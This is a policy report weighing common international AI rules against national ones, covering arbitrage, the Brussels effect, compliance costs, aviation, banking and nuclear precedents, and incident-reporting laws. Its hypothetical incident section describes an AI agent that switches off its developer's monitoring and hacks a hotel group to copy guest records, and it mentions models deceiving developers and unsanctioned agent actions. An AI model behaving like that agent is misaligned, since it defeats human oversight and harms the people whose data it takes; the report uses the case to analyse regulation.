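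A common rule is better than separate national rules when the cross-border harm it prevents is greater than the loss from giving countries a rule they don't want. Suppose the people of one country want AI hiring tools regulated at a strictness of 3 out of 10 and the people of another want 7, and each country's loss is the square of the distance between the rule it wants and the rule it gets. A common rule at 5 gives each country a loss of 4, or 8 in total, while separate rules cause no loss. But if the first country's laxer rule also caused a loss of 12 in the second, and the common rule prevented that loss, the common rule would be better.

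Oates's theorem and the calculation about the host country don't conflict, because whether uniform standards are better depends on how much harm crosses borders compared with how much people's preferences differ. Biased hiring software mostly hurts applicants in the country where the employer uses it, and countries disagree about how far to restrict employers. An engineered disease can spread to every country, and almost everyone wants to prevent that.

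A host with a reason to refuse the measure has the same reason to refuse the treaty, which is a harder problem for advocates of a standard. If the two hosts, the United States and China, each bear a quarter of the harm and both adopt the measure, each avoids 5 units of harm, gives up 4 to comply, and comes out 1 ahead. But a host that stays out while the other complies avoids 2.5 and gives up nothing. Each would therefore like the other to go first, and signing a treaty doesn't change that unless somebody can detect and penalize cheating.

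Other countries have some room to bargain. In this example, half of the harm falls on them, so they save 10 if both hosts comply. Whatever the other host does, a host is 1.5 worse off if it adopts the measure than if it refuses, so a reward or penalty worth more than 1.5 to each host would be enough to make both comply. Access to a large market might be a sufficient incentive.

The argument is also narrower than its advocates sometimes suggest. It supports a binding rule wherever developers train dangerous models, but it gives countries like Chile or Kenya little reason to write the same duties into national law before they have such developers, except as a condition for selling models there.

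### Moving to the laxest country

Shipping shows how far regulatory arbitrage can go. Owners have registered a large share of the world's merchant fleet in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, often with no other connection to those countries. Port authorities responded by inspecting foreign ships when they dock.

Arbitrage by firms can lead to a race to the bottom among governments, in which each weakens its rules to keep or attract companies. This matters more if one lax country can undermine the protection of all the others. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described such a case in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). On a low-lying round island, each landowner builds a dike on their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so its height determines how well the whole island is protected.

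When everyone's safety depends on the least protective country, it equals min(*x₁*, *x₂*, …, *xₙ*), where *xᵢ* is the protection country *i* provides. Open-weight models fit this formula fairly well. Once a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, people everywhere can copy them, and countries with strict rules can't recall them.

Hirshleifer was more hopeful than people who use his dike example to argue for compulsory standards. No neighbour can make up for a missing dike, so landowners have less temptation to leave the work to others, and those with similar wealth and similar land should voluntarily build to about the same height. Voluntary building fails when a landowner can't afford a dike or doesn't mind flooding. Neighbours can pay for a poor landowner's dike, which may do more good than requiring one.

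Evidence that AI companies actually behave like shipowners is thin. The best-known cases involve a company keeping a product out of a strict market.

| Company | What it did | Rules involved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | Opened its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries and territories, none of them in the EU | Data protection law | Launched in the EU about two months later |
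| OpenAI, 2023 | Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might leave the EU if it couldn't comply | Draft AI Act | Said within days that it had no plans to leave |
| Apple, 2024 | Held back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU | Digital Markets Act, a competition law | Released them on iPhones there in spring 2025 |
| Meta, 2024 | Withheld the licence for its Llama vision models from people and firms based in the EU | Mainly data protection law | Kept the exclusion in the licence for its next generation, Llama 4 |

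Only Altman's threat was about AI rules as such, and he withdrew it. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulators when a product isn't ready. Still, these cases are evidence that rules can delay products, and Europeans went without them in the meantime. The Meta case shows a further weakness, because refusing a licence stops a law-abiding European company from using the model but hardly stops a criminal who finds a copy of the weights.

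Moving the whole company is much rarer. The AI startup Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, apparently because of US limits on investment and chip sales to Chinese firms, which have little to do with safety rules. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines sales of new crypto tokens after the US securities regulator signalled in July 2017 that securities law could apply to them. Issuers could probably change the place of sale cheaply because they sold tokens online to buyers anywhere. A frontier developer would probably find moving harder because it needs data centres, electricity and a few hundred scarce engineers, who might have to relocate.

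Moving abroad wouldn't free a developer from European law if it still wanted European customers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might exploit gaps in the EU's AI Act, cites the Act's Recital 22, under which the law can apply to a provider abroad if people in the EU use its system's output.

Regulatory arbitrage can also occur under a uniform law. The AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that providers will shop around for the most lenient one. This is plausible, and a single text alone wouldn't prevent it, because member states would also have to supervise providers in the same way.

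Governments seem to feel competitive pressure. *The Washington Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes European leaders calling for a pause in the AI Act as the Trump administration loosened US rules. The EU later postponed its high-risk duties, although late technical standards also contributed to the delay. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards countries with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes that warning and disputes its premise that safety oversight slows developers so much that a country must give it up to compete. It also calls the idea of China as an AI "wild west" largely a myth, which is consistent with the checks that Chinese chatbots must pass before release.

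Rules on frontier developers have recently tightened, though a race to the bottom should have loosened them. 김동원 of ZDNet Korea observed in November 2026 that duties companies used to take on voluntarily are becoming legal ones, first in the EU and some US states and now in Australia's plans. Competitive pressure may explain why the new laws are weak more than it explains whether governments pass them. New York, for example, cut its law back to roughly California's level.

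### The cost of many rulebooks

In October 2026 Frederico Costa, who heads Asia-Pacific AI policy for Amazon's cloud business, told a conference in Seoul that the largest costs seldom come from any one country's rules. He complained that companies have to rebuild the same service slightly differently for each market (김, 2026, *같은 AI도 나라 바뀌면 다시 만들어야"…AWS가 짚은 규제 장벽*). South Korea has a statute, Japan has lighter rules, Singapore relies on frameworks and India applies its existing laws.

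Costa cited a survey in which European firms spent about 40 percent of their technology budgets on compliance. Amazon's *Majority of European businesses now use AI* gives 42 percent and reports that 81 percent of businesses said these costs had risen over three years. Amazon commissioned the research from the consultancy Strand Partners, according to GITEX Europe, a technology trade fair. The figure covers all compliance, so it can't show the cost of AI rules, let alone the cost of differences between them.

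Costa said that firms unsure of their legal duties planned about 20 percent less AI investment than others. The gap was 28 percent in an earlier survey, in Amazon's *AI adoption outpaces early mobile phone uptake*. Uncertainty may discourage investment, but the gap may also arise because firms with little interest in AI have little reason to learn the rules.

In 2021 the European Commission, which had proposed the AI Act and paid for the research, estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, whose donors include technology companies, estimated the same year that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on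 the Commission's study replied that the overhead behind the €31 billion figure applied only to high-risk systems, perhaps 5 to 15 percent of all AI systems, and only to firms that would otherwise have taken none of the required precautions.

The argument for uniformity depends on how much each additional set of rules adds to compliance costs, which none of these estimates measures. Law firms describe the burden but don't estimate its cost. *Patchwork vs Framework* (Bowen and Lölfing, 2026) contrasts the EU's single framework with the fragmented US system of state and other laws, and describes growing difficulties for businesses that operate under both. Bowen and Lölfing are lawyers who advise such businesses, so they see the problem closely but also earn money from it.

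Even a good estimate might not justify one rule for every country. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that evaluating a model costs €2 million and preparing the paperwork for one country costs €100,000. A developer that repeats the evaluation in each of ten countries pays €21 million. If the countries keep their own paperwork but accept the same evaluation, it pays €3 million. If they adopt one rule and one form, it pays €2.1 million. Nearly all of the saving comes from accepting each other's tests, which the countries could do while keeping different thresholds, regulators and fines.

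That kind of acceptance is still uncommon. Costa recommends shared reference points such as ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. But a company that has followed both still has to prove separately that it complies with the EU's AI Act. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) offers a way to reuse the same documents across all three, but acknowledges that an ISO certificate doesn't establish legal conformity. Only the EU's own harmonised standards, once adopted, will give a firm a presumption of conformity with the Act.

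A uniform text doesn't necessarily make compliance simple, either. Amazon complains that businesses in Europe face 27 different regulatory frameworks, although the EU has gone further than anywhere else in harmonizing its rules. In September 2026 the law firm Slaughter and May wrote that many of the most important questions for AI providers under the EU's AI Act remained unclear. A vague global rule could leave every company with the same costly uncertainty.

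### Whether firms follow the strictest rule everywhere

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread without any treaty. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, sets out the theory and doubts that it fits AI. The theory relies on the EU's large market, its ability to enforce its rules and its preference for strict ones. It also requires that firms cannot avoid the EU by moving their business elsewhere (which Bradford calls inelasticity) and that making a separate version of the product for Europe is impractical or too expensive (non-divisibility). A firm that wants to sell everywhere then follows the strictest rule everywhere.

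The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is the standard example of one jurisdiction's rules spreading to others. It had a *de facto* effect on what firms do, as companies such as Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global business. It also had a *de jure* effect on what governments enact, as California's 2018 privacy act and Brazil's data protection law both drew on the European model.

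One effect can lead to the other. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) imagines Guatemalan companies that comply with the AI Act so that they can export to Europe. Competitors at home don't bear that cost, so the exporters lobby their government to impose the same rules on everybody. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which compares South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, lists four ways in which the Act can affect a firm there:

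- The law may apply to it directly, for instance because people in the EU use its system's output.
- A European customer may write the requirements into a contract.
- Proof of good AI governance may become a practical condition for winning European business.
- A supervisor at home, such as a banking regulator, may start asking questions even where the Act's reach is uncertain.

A Kenyan bank could therefore find itself following European rules that no Kenyan legislator voted for.

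So far, few governments have copied the EU AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* describes Peru as the exception, with two AI laws modeled on the EU's, but casts doubt on whether Peru has the oversight to enforce them. South Korea borrowed many of the Act's categories and then narrowed them. The Act's effect on firms is still unsettled.

Schwab and colleagues credit Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, with the objection that a developer can vary the paperwork without changing the model. Christoph, who published the objection in April 2026, contrasts AI law with the GDPR. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data. Running a second, weaker system would then have been an added expense, whereas a second set of AI documents costs little.

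Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may mean changing the model itself, though he thinks the EU could shape practice only by specifying the changes early enough. M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an AI safety group in Nairobi, takes the opposing view that the EU's safety measures apply to the model itself. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda concluded in October 2025 that the Code of Practice would become the global minimum for developers that sign it. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) likewise describes the safety chapter as aimed at models that pose systemic risk, and predicts that it will change how frontier companies work.

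Both sides are partly right, because the answer varies from one measure to the next. The table gives a rough judgement.

| Measure | Could a developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Risk reports and disclosures | Easily, by sending them only to the AI Office |
| Filters that screen prompts and answers | Mostly, by switching them on according to the customer's location |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Yes, but only by keeping and testing a second version |
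| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Hardly, since the result holds for the same model everywhere |
| Protecting the model's weights from theft | No, since a thief takes the same file whichever customers it serves |

The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for security and testing, which are also the measures that matter most when one stolen or untested model can hurt people in many countries. But a developer that finds a danger through testing could still add a filter only for European customers, and a regulator outside Europe might never hear of the result.

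Companies can't always split their customers neatly. During the export controls of June 2026, Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality. Sorting by location is easier, as Google showed when it kept Bard out of the EU.

The objection is much stronger for ordinary AI products. Crum points out that customers can switch AI applications without losing a network of friends or sellers, as they would if they left a social media platform. Software developers and car makers adapt the models to their own customers, so the market is likely to be more fragmented than the market for online platforms. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022) predicted only a limited Brussels effect, partly because companies already design many smartphone apps separately for different countries. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) was more optimistic,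 but the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of it also says that parts of the EU's regime probably won't spread.

It is hard to tell how much the Code has changed company practice so far. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the Code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done voluntarily. If a developer was testing for weapons risks before the Code existed, its testing today isn't evidence of European influence. The Code also binds only those who sign. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, though the Act itself applies to both companies.

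This argument is in some tension with the fear of arbitrage, since a company can't both flee a strict rule and follow it everywhere. Its choice depends on how much it needs the strict market. Developers need European customers, so they are more likely to comply than to leave. But if the Brussels effect works well, governments hardly need a treaty to get one standard for frontier models, though that standard will be the EU's, and people outside the EU have no vote on it.

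### One mistake, repeated everywhere

An error in a single standard also affects every country that adopts it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI systems by use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. EU lawmakers added such rules after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If countries had adopted the 2021 draft as a global treaty, they would have needed every signatory's consent to correct the omission.

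Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, argue that the EU's AI Act tries to protect fundamental rights with product-safety methods that are too limited for the job. Countries that copy it could spread an approach that weakens the rights it is supposed to protect. Siegmann and Anderljung conclude that if the EU's rules are likely to spread, their design matters to the whole world.

The danger of a uniform standard depends on which part of the rule is uniform. Suppose any one panel of experts has a 20 percent chance of getting its work badly wrong. With a single global panel, there is a 20 percent chance that every country gets it wrong. If three countries use separate panels that make independent mistakes, the chance that all three get it wrong is 0.8 percent.

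Suppose three countries each have an independent 20 percent chance of making a mistake. If they are testing a model for a dangerous ability, all three will miss it only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and a country that finds it can warn the others. If they are each deciding which models developers may publish, the chance that at least one country's rule is too weak is about 49 percent (1 − 0.8³), and one weak rule is enough to expose all three, just as one low dike is enough to flood the whole island in Hirshleifer's example.

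In practice, testers' mistakes aren't independent, because testers read the same papers and borrow each other's methods. This makes variety less valuable than the calculation suggests, but it doesn't reverse the result. Countries have good reason to vary their test methods, but much less reason to vary their minimum protection against dangers that spread across borders.

Variety can also help governments learn. Crum prefers experimentalist governance, a theory developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, to the Brussels effect. In this theory, governments that share a broad goal but don't know which measures work best each try their own, monitor one another's results, and copy what succeeds. Rules may converge over time, or stay different where conditions differ. Crum sees the AI Act as an experiment of this kind, since it leaves most uses to national authorities and puts general-purpose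 models under a central office, and one approach may eventually prove better.

In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis argued that states should be free to experiment, provided they did so "without risk to the rest of the country". Rules on AI in hiring meet that condition fairly well. If Denmark's approach fails, the harm falls on Danes, and other governments can learn from it. Rules on releasing a model that could help start an epidemic don't meet it, because a failed experiment in one country could kill people in all of them.

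Countries can also learn from each other's evaluations only if their officials can interpret the results. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, proposes a common reporting format. Each report would give the model version, the testers' access, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether an evaluation met its own criteria, even if countries used different test methods. Christoph admits that countries hoping to build an AI industry may still prefer their own system, even a more expensive one, because it trains local evaluators.

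### Who writes the standard

Most of the world has had little part in writing the rules that might become universal. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) use "Global Majority" for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been economically marginalised and whose people have been treated as ethnic minorities. They argue that Western governments and companies dominate AI governance, and that these countries are often invited to sign agreements only after the text is settled. For example, five Latin American states took part in drafting the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, but no African state did.

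Who takes part affects which risks are listed. The African Union's AI strategy, which its executive council endorsed in 2024, sorts risks into four groups: environmental, system-level, structural, and risks to African values. Environmental risks include electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres that compete with people for water, while structural risks include unemployment and unequal access to AI. Okolo and Raji connect the environmental emphasis to the continent's experience of pollution from mining and oil, much of it caused by foreign companies. The EU's risk categories are built around what particular systems and models do, so a government that adopted them unchanged would have no obvious category for water shortages caused by data centres.

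Material disadvantages make this harder to correct later. Okolo and Raji cite 2024 figures showing that 37 percent of people in Africa used the internet, compared with 67 percent worldwide, and describe how talented researchers leave for countries with better pay and equipment. A government with few AI specialists can attend the meeting where others agree on a standard and still struggle to challenge its technical annex.

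ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) also criticises the export of European rules, calling it "regulatory imperialism", but for different reasons. ITIF argues that copying the GDPR has already greatly harmed innovation in poorer countries, and wants alternatives to EU-style harmonisation for AI. Okolo and Raji want governments in these countries to help write the rules, and call for more regional cooperation and more money for research and policy staff. Forty-nine of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a joint declaration on AI in 2025, so many governments can agree on a text they draft themselves.

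These critics therefore object more to who writes common standards than to the standards themselves. Countries without developers would gain a great deal from a strict rule on the United States and China, since they bear part of the harm and none of the cost of prevention. A rule that applied only to frontier developers would also place no direct requirements on a Nigerian bank or a Kenyan startup. But the governments of such countries would still need a say in which abilities count as dangerous, and in whether laboratories test the safeguards in Hausa and Swahili as well as in English.

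## Common standards carried out by national authorities

Countries can agree on some parts of a rule and handle the rest themselves. For example, they can share a definition of a serious incident while each keeps its own regulator, courts and fines. Governments already regulate aircraft, banks and nuclear material in roughly this way. They have started to build similar arrangements for AI, though most are voluntary.

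### What governments have agreed so far

| Instrument | What it makes common | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Aims: human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A treaty that binds states which ratify it, with no fines |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | A questionnaire for developers | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages its AI | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
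| International network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Test methods | No legal duties |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Evaluation methods and incident alerts | A political promise |
| UN framework | Not yet written | None |

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including three Council members. The convention gives governments considerable freedom. Each must apply it to its own public bodies, but can either apply the same duties to private companies or take other measures that serve the same aims. Park notes that Switzerland planned to draft a bill to carry out the convention by the end of 2026 and wanted any changes to be as specific to each sector as possible. Another country could comply through one general AI law. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate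 the text, but according to Schwab and colleagues none came from continental East Asia, so neither China nor South Korea took part.

In 2023 the G7 agreed a code of conduct for advanced AI under the name Hiroshima Process. Developers who want to show that they follow it answer a questionnaire in seven sections, including risk evaluation, security and incident handling, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. Readers can compare organisations because they all answer the same questions, but nobody checks whether the answers are true.

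Under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside auditor certifies that a company assigns responsibility for its AI, assesses the risks and keeps reviewing its procedures. The certificate covers those procedures, not the product, so two certified companies could sell models that differ greatly in safety.

The network of safety institutes that ran the joint language tests in 2025 is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States, the EU and South Korea were among its ten founding members, but China was not. In February 2026, the network published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations, according to the World Internet Conference. China has helped to create a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to found in Shanghai in July 2026. It is supposed to promote beneficial, safe and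 fair AI.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, comes closest to splitting a rule into common and national parts. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a standard format for publishing non-sensitive results, and a shared public repository for tests. They also want to align how they classify incidents. But the safety standards are those "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which also oversee compliance. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, but they will support outside evaluation only where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

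The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine governments, adding Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, dropping the Japanese developer Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the signatories' urgent priorities. South Korea is on neither list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Both countries that host frontier developers are therefore missing from the agreement, though two of the leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French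 safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went much further. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He can't oblige them to do this. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, so even supporters of a common framework want it to leave room for national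 choices.

### Aircraft, banks and nuclear material

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned people's trust because governments held their makers to account, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Aviation, nuclear energy and banking all combine international rules with national authorities, but they divide responsibilities differently.

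| Field | Fixed internationally | Left to states | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Minimum standards in the annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944 | Certifying aircraft, licensing pilots and airlines, penalties | Auditors from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, and other countries' regulators |
| Bank capital | The Basel minimum: shareholders' money worth at least 4.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent | Turning the minimum into law, supervising banks, setting higher requirements | Members of the Basel Committee, who grade one another's rules |
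| Nuclear material | What material a state must declare, and how much of it matters | Whether to use nuclear power, national records, safety rules | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |

In aviation, a country that can't meet a standard must notify ICAO of the difference. Countries must accept one another's certificates of airworthiness as long as the requirements behind them meet the international minimum. A country that falls short risks its airlines' access to foreign airports. In August 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judged that South Korea's oversight fell below ICAO's standards, which stopped Korean airlines from adding services to the United States. The Korean government revised its aviation law and hired more inspectors, and the FAA restored the country's rating that December.

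Flying has become much safer under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines, radar and training explain part of the improvement, so the figures don't isolate the effect of common standards.

Relying on another country's approval saves duplicate work, but it can also spread one regulator's mistake to other countries, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own staff, and regulators elsewhere largely accepted the result. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, and the European regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again.

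The Basel Committee, whose members come from 28 jurisdictions including the United States, China, the EU and South Korea, has no legal power, so its members agree on minimum standards and put them into their own law. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs €7 billion of its shareholders' money, including a buffer. But large banks may use their own models to decide how risky each loan is. In 2013 the Committee asked 32 banks to assess the same hypothetical loans and found that differences between their models could move a bank's capital ratio from 10 percent to anywhere between 8 and 12. A bank could therefore pass or fail the same threshold depending on how it measured risk.

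In 2014 the Basel Committee rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", but the EU faced no penalty. In 2019 US regulators loosened requirements for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size, partly by exempting them from a liquidity rule based on the Basel one. The Federal Reserve called this approach "tailoring". The bank failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that tailoring had weakened standards and supervision. The case is evidence against adapting an international minimum to domestic politics, although the review also blamed the bank's managers and the officials who supervised it.

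The nuclear system has the most precise thresholds. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which someone could make a bomb, and its inspectors try to detect the loss of that amount within a set time. They compare a state's records with what they find and use seals and cameras between visits. Before 1991 they mostly checked what states declared. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, some of it at Tuwaitha, a complex they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places, but states can decline it.

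### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

All three systems depend on things that regulators can measure more accurately than the danger of an AI model. Eight kilograms of plutonium is the same amount in every country and every decade. A model's score on a test of hacking ability depends on its tools, its instructions and how hard the testers try, so it is more like a bank's estimate of its own risk. Computation is easy to measure, but the computing thresholds in AI laws go out of date as developers learn to get more from the same amount of it.

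Aviation regulators also have a long record of accidents and know how many flights had none. Nobody has comparable figures for frontier AI, so regulators have to judge from tests what a model might do. Methods change quickly, too. An ICAO standard typically takes about two years from proposal to use, and several generations of models may be replaced in that time.

Countries also have less leverage over AI than over aviation. A government can refuse to let an airline land, and it can threaten a company that sells a model in its market, but an escaped agent or downloaded model weights can enter the country without its permission.

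The nuclear comparison is weakest on who gets inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections of states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five states it recognises as nuclear powers can choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agreement would have to require inspections in the United States and China, whose position in AI resembles that of the nuclear powers, because there would be little to inspect in countries without frontier developers.

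The aviation system's rules for investigating accidents would be easier to copy. An annex to the Chicago Convention defines an accident, makes the country where it happened responsible for the investigation, and lets the country where the aircraft was built take part. Investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days. They aim to prevent another accident, while courts decide on blame separately. AI has no common definition of an incident, and the same event can have different consequences in each jurisdiction.

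### One incident under five sets of rules

Suppose that at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that an agent running on its released model has switched off the developer's monitoring and broken into an international hotel group's computers. The agent has copied the records of ten million guests, two million of them in China. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The model is the one from the beginning of this report, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and on sale everywhere. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

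| Jurisdiction | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
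| California (SB 53) | Loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights, that kills or injures; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Close to California's definition | 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
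| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | "Safety accidents", which the Act does not define | None in the Act for a single accident | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, for disobeying an order |
| China (cybersecurity law) | Cybersecurity incidents above a set size, such as a leak of more than a million people's data | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Usually the provincial cyberspace office | 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |

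The hotel group, as the victim, would face the earliest deadline. Its Chinese business would have to report the leak by four in the afternoon, and its Korean business would have until noon on Tuesday to report the intrusion under a separate law on communications networks. The Korean report can go to the ministry that enforces the AI Basic Act, but the hotel may not know that an AI agent was responsible. The developer does know. According to 김동원 of ZDNet Korea, the AI Basic Act requires the developer to monitor and respond to accidents and submit the results to the minister. The Act itself doesn't set a deadline for the developer to tell the ministry about this accident.

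The EU would expect the developer's first report by Saturday 6 March. If the developer had not signed the Code, it would have to work out for itself what "without undue delay" means.

Any report would be due by noon on Thursday in New York and by 16 March in California, but the developer might not have to report to either state. The agent hurt nobody, and the damage was too small to be catastrophic. The incident counts under California's definition only if the agent's interference with monitoring was deceptive and showed that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The developer would make that judgement first, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. More strangely, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the developer's best model, the developer would have five days to tell the EU, but it wouldn't have to tell California unless the theft led to death or injury.

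The recipients of reports and the penalties differ largely because of national institutions. The EU has an office for general-purpose models, and China has a hierarchy of cyberspace offices. California had no AI regulator, so lawmakers chose the agency that already handled emergencies. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties in many middle powers also run through channels built for other purposes. Fines based on turnover are familiar in EU competition and privacy law, whereas Korea's small fine fits its government's wish to regulate as little as possible. A common standard could leave these recipients and penalties unchanged.

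Institutional differences explain the reporting deadlines much less well. California and New York supervise mostly the same companies under similar laws, yet California gives them five times as long to report. New York's financial regulator already gives banks 72 hours to report cyberattacks, the same deadline as in the state's AI law, but legislators wrote that number into the bill before they gave the job to that regulator. The EU's deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days are the same as those in its medical devices law, where they apply to public health threats, deaths and other serious incidents. That schedule makes sense for a faulty pacemaker, but there is no particular reason it should suit an AI agent. The gap in the Korean Act can't be due to a lack of capacity, since the ministry already receives reports of hacking within 24 hours.

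The definitions are harder to classify. California's condition that somebody must be hurt may be an oversight, or a concession made to reach agreement with developers who feared having to report every intrusion. Either way, it doesn't reflect a local difference that would make a stolen model less dangerous in California.

These rules also share some gaps. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, Gomez and colleagues compared the Californian and EU rules and found that neither has a way to add up related incidents that are too small to report individually. Neither requires developers to report near misses or provides for faster action when the harm would be irreversible. If the hotel group's defences had stopped the agent, nobody would have had to report it under either law, though the agent would have behaved the same way. Having no way to add up small incidents could matter in practice,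 since in July 2026 the British AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real systems and people over ten test runs.

### Proposals for dividing up a rule

The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, published in 2025, lists 29 pieces of information that a report might contain, makes seven mandatory and lets governments adapt the rest. In the hotel example, the developer could send one report to every authority, and each authority would keep its own deadline and penalty. The World Internet Conference recommends building on this framework. It also suggests joint emergency exercises like those the World Health Organization held for disease outbreaks in April 2026. Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries the conference assessed have stable arrangements for notifying one another of risks and rehearsing a response.

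Sangchul Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, favours "context-specific" national laws, which fit the rules to each use of AI, over "horizontal" laws, which apply one package of duties to all high-risk AI. Internationally, he prefers a network of national safety institutes to a central agency like the IAEA, but he thinks the institutes need common measurements to work together.

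He divides AI by the task it performs and gives each category its own aims.

| Type of AI | Example | Aims |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Self-driving cars | Safety |
| Allocative | Choosing job applicants | Fairness and explainability |
| Punitive | Assessing suspects | Accuracy and explainability |
| Cognitive | Recognising faces | Accuracy, robustness and privacy |
| Generative | Chatbots and image generators | Preventing misuse and infringement |

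International industry standards would define how to measure each aim, and national law would decide how to act on the result. For example, hiring software might recommend 30 of every 100 applicants from one region and 21 of every 100 from another. An international standard could define the measure as the lower rate divided by the higher, which here is 0.7. The US government has long used 0.8 as a rough warning threshold for discrimination in hiring, so American officials might investigate the software. A stricter country could set its threshold at 0.9 and a more lenient one at 0.6. Officials in all these countries would understand one another's reports, and a developer would need to run the calculation only once.

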